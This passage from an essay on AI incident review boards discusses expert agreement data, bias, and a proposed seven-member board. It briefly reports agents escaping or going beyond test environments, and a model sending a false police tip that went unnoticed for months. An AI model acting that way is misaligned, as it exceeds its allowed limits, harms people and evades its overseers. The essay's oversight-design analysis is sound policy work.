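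According to Larrick and Feiler, people need a predictable task and prompt, clear feedback to learn skill from experience. AI safety researchers have both for some questions, such as whether a filter stops a known attack. They have neither when judging how often releasing a new kind of model leads to serious harm, because there have been few such releases and the harm may take years to appear.

If researchers share a skill in judging work in their field, they should at least agree with one another. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this agreement in *TASTE*. They had an AI model write 135 proposals for safety research in answer to 45 questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their scores in pairs, then revised them. The two pairs worked separately, so Baig and colleagues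 could compare the pairs' preferences.

| Preferences compared | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strongly confident, before discussion | 59% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs of proposals | 77% (estimated) |

Chance agreement would be 50%, so before any filtering, the researchers hardly agreed about which of two proposals on the same question was better. Discussing them with one colleague did not bring their judgements closer to those of the two people they hadn't talked to. Only the strongly confident judgements improved.

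For the final set, Baig and colleagues kept strongly confident judgements in which one researcher had scored two proposals at least two points apart. Often no one in the other pair of researchers had scored both proposals, so they randomly drew one of that pair's scores for each proposal and compared the two. This gave 77% agreement, which they suspect is slightly too low because people use the scale differently. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs of proposals where one other researcher had scored both.

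Agreement also limits how accurate the researchers can be. If each one picks the better proposal with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, two of them agree with this probability:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53% implies that each researcher picks correctly about 62% of the time, and 77% implies about 87%. But if the researchers share a mistaken belief, they will agree more often without being right more often. The benchmark treats the researchers' preferences as the correct answers, so it can't reveal a shared mistake.

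The 77% figure therefore applies to clear cases. A board is more likely to review less clear ones, since a company rarely needs a board to recognize an obviously reckless release.

Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. They traced 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading the proposal and 9% to one person not knowing about earlier work. A careful board could avoid most of those. But 23% came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% from giving different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success. The researchers would probably still disagree for those two reasons if they sat on a board.

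In *TASTE*, ten researchers judged research proposals rather than deployment decisions. They spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, according to a commenter on the forum version, and a real review would allow far more time. They came from just two organisations, and the study had no novices, so it can't show whether experience in AI safety improves this kind of judgement.

Baig and colleagues advise anyone who collects such judgements to match researchers to their narrower specialities. Boards should do the same, because an AI safety expert who studies deception in models may know little about containing an agent during a security test.

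The study also gives a reason not to give an AI model a seat for now. The best model tested agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, and changing the order in which a model read two proposals could shift its stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

### AI engineers and safety researchers

An incident file might include training logs, evaluation scores, and messages about why a test was skipped, much of which means little to an outsider. Engineers and safety researchers can say whether a better test existed at the time, how long it would have taken, and whether other companies were running it. Davis's scorecard for intelligence failures depends on those facts.

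Experienced evaluators are also likely to bring the field's habits to the board. Two of them might see the internet access in AISI's July tests as normal practice rather than a choice someone should have defended. NASA's engineers similarly came to accept foam loss. Evaluators' knowledge may also make the outcome harder to ignore, as it did for the baseball fans in Knoll and Arkes's experiment, and they would almost certainly have heard the outcome already.

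Many will also have ties to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, had thirteen authors and five advisers. By the time it appeared, one author had moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives incident reports, and one adviser to OpenAI. These moves show how small the pool of people is, but they don't discredit the report.

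Suppose a third of the qualified researchers had recently worked for, owned shares in or received funding from any given large company. If a board picked its two AI specialists without considering which company was under review, both would be free of ties to that company only 44% of the time (2/3 × 2/3), so the board would need a list of substitutes. It would also need to check for researchers at rival companies and well-known critics of the company, since they have something at stake too.

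The case for including these members is inferred. It seems obvious that a board needs someone who understands the evidence, and the centrifuge specialists who were right about Iraq's aluminium tubes show that the right speciality can help. But in experiments with doctors, pilots and insolvency professionals, knowing the outcome of a decision substantially affected how they judged it. None of these experiments tested AI researchers.

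### Investigation experts

Trained investigators know how to preserve evidence, interview people who fear for their jobs, and keep investigating after they find a plausible cause. In MacLean and Schael's experiment, professionals mistook fewer opinions for facts than students did. The safety experts in Lea and colleagues' study also preferred recommendations that were more likely to prevent a repeat of the incident.

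The evidence on experts' bias is mixed. Lea's experts judged more mildly than the public, while MacLean and Dror's workplace investigators blamed the worker more than students did. In Lea's study, a death also raised the share who chose punishment by about as much among experts as among the public. A board with two investigators could choose them from different traditions, such as hospital safety and industrial accidents. This would keep one tradition's habits from becoming the board's starting point, though it wouldn't remove the effect of the outcome on the investigators' judgments.

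Investigators from other industries would have no stake in AI companies and no attachment to the field's customs. They might ask why the agents had internet access, a question nobody in the field thought to ask. They would have more trouble investigating the model's behavior, because interviewing techniques are of little use on a set of weights. Investigators can run the model again, but AISI needed alignment researchers to do this for its July test.

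This is the only seat for which experiments provide direct evidence of a relevant skill. Those experiments took place in hospitals and workplaces, so applying their results to AI incidents is an inference.

### Security and human-factors specialists

Both the Hugging Face breach and AISI's July incident involved agents escaping or going beyond a test environment. Security specialists know how such environments usually fail, and they get better feedback than most safety researchers because they learn within hours whether a break-in attempt worked. That makes their estimates of how foreseeable a breach was more useful than a general impression of the risk.

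Security specialists are probably prone to hindsight bias, because a break-in looks obvious once someone has traced it. Each step leads to the next, and Roese and Vohs found that a good causal story increases hindsight bias. A board could check for this by asking a security specialist to find the weak points in the system as it stood before the break-in, then seeing whether the actual route is among them. This check is untested, and the whole argument about the security specialist's seat is inferred.

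Human-factors specialists study what people can notice and do in their working conditions. They would ask who was supposed to be watching the agents, what that person's screen showed, and how many false alarms it had already shown that week. Hoefer describes an episode in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. An engineer would want to know why the model sent the tip, and a human-factors specialist would also want to know why nobody saw it for about two months.

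Such specialists tend to look for causes in the system rather than the individual. Lea's non-clinical experts, who included human-factors engineers, held staff less responsible than any other group did. That leniency suits a nurse who picked up the wrong syringe in a badly lit room much better than an executive who read a warning and released a model anyway. The evidence for the leniency is experimental but comes from very few people, and the benefit to an AI board is inferred.

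### Lay members and acceptable risk

A deployment decision involves an estimate and a value judgement. Suppose a release has a probability p of going wrong, with harm H, and delaying it would cost D. Delay is better when:

p × H > D, or H / D > 1 / p

With p at 27%, as in the made-up GPT-4o example, the harm has to be about four times as bad as the delay to justify waiting. Specialists can usefully debate the 27%, but they have no special authority on whether a chatbot that feeds some users' delusions is four times as bad as everyone else waiting a few weeks for an improved product.

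The case for lay members is that most of the people who bear the risk of a release don't work in AI. The psychologist Paul Slovic showed in the 1980s that experts' risk ratings of technologies closely followed the expected number of deaths, while lay people also cared about whether a technology could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations. Slovic did not regard these concerns as errors. A board of only engineers could overlook them.

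The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, however, has argued that giving lay fears more influence can lead to worse decisions, because people who feel strongly about a danger tend to neglect how unlikely it is. A lay board member who has just read about a death may do the same. In Lea's study, the public held staff more responsible than any other group did, and in the online repeat of the bypass case most people thought outcomes should count when judging a decision.

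Neither result shows that lay members would have a larger outcome gap than specialists. Lea's study was too small to show whether the public's gap differed from the experts'. The experimental evidence against including lay members is therefore weaker than it looks, and the argument for including them is political, so experiments can't settle it.

The Commons committee holds that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. That supports taking the decision away from companies, but it also counts against lay seats, because two people appointed by a minister have no mandate from anyone. A board could meet this objection by applying a risk limit set by a legislature. The committee lists the lack of such limits as the first of its ten gaps, so for now a board would have to judge without them, and it seems better to include the affected public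 than to leave them out.

Lay members may also defer to specialists, especially when there is only one of them. Having two would help.

People affected by an incident should give evidence on their own case but not vote on it. The former victims in Lea's study judged staff more harshly, but affected people may also have evidence. For example, the maintainer who caught the malicious code in the July incident could have told a board how close it came to getting through. Someone with experience of a different incident could hold a lay seat.

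### Staff of the company under review

The staff who made the decision should sit on the board but shouldn't vote. They know best what they believed that day and where the documents are, and a board without them would get the facts wrong. But their jobs and their employer's reputation are at stake, and their memories will have shifted to fit the outcome, as OpenAI's account of its testers' comments may have done. Heuer also expected people to judge their own past work too leniently.

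The NTSB's party system suits AI incident reviews. The company involved sends engineers, not lawyers. They explain the systems, correct factual mistakes and comment on a draft, while others write the analysis. Decades of practice support this system, but no experiment has tested it. Aviation investigations also include rival parties who can contradict a manufacturer, whereas an AI incident may involve only one company. When AISI and Anthropic published separate reviews of the same test, their opposing interests provided some of that check.

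Candour is the harder problem. Hoefer points out that a report stating what failed and what engineers knew at the time helps prevent the next incident, but could help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. A board could ask legislators for protection like the NTSB's, which would keep its conclusions out of damages suits while leaving the underlying facts available. GovAI has similarly proposed a trial of legal protection. The board would also need the power to demand documents, because a company that shares records voluntarily can stop.

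### One possible board of seven

The following board is a sketch that draws on the arguments above. No one has tested a board like it.

| Seat | Background | Rates the technical judgement | Rates the acceptability of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Accident investigator from another industry, full time | Yes | Yes |
| AI engineer | Has released or operated large models | Yes | Yes |
| Safety researcher | Specialises in the kind of failure under review | Yes | Yes |
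| Security specialist | Has tested or defended isolated systems | Yes | Yes |
| Human-factors specialist | Has worked on monitoring in a field such as aviation or medicine | Yes | Yes |
| Lay member | No career or money in AI | No | Yes |
| Lay member | Affected by an earlier technology or safety failure | No | Yes |

Only two of the seven members come from the AI field, and they can't outvote the other three who rate the technical questions. If those three don't understand the evidence, they will either defer to the two or vote on impressions. The two AI members should therefore each write a separate explanation of the file, and the others should read both. The board would also bring in outside specialists as non-voting witnesses on particular questions. Averaging the five technical ratings would cancel out much of the members' personal error.

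The work would go in this order:

1. The board's permanent staff collect every relevant document from a fixed period before the decision. The company's engineers check the file for errors of fact, and its lawyers have no part in this.
2. Before seeing the file, members agree in writing which standards applied on the day of the decision.
3. Members rate the file separately, without the outcome where the staff can hide it. The five technical members say what risk the company should have expected, and all seven say whether that risk was acceptable.
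4. The staff reveal what happened. Members may revise their ratings if they give reasons.
5. The company's staff and the people affected give evidence, and the board goes back to the file for anything they bring up.
6. Members discuss the case and vote, first on the company's technical judgement and then on the risk.
7. The board publishes its findings, both sets of ratings and any dissent, and checks a year later what the company has changed.

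Members hear the company's account late so that the explanation it settled on after the incident doesn't shape how they read the documents. The two votes are separate so that a member who thinks a risk was unacceptable doesn't also conclude that the engineers misjudged its size.

Members should serve fixed terms, and neither the companies nor a single department should be able to dismiss them. They should also choose their own cases, perhaps four incidents, four near misses and four ordinary releases picked at random each year. The board would then see how often it finds the same faults in releases that nobody complained about, and companies couldn't assume that a launch that drew no complaints would never be reviewed.
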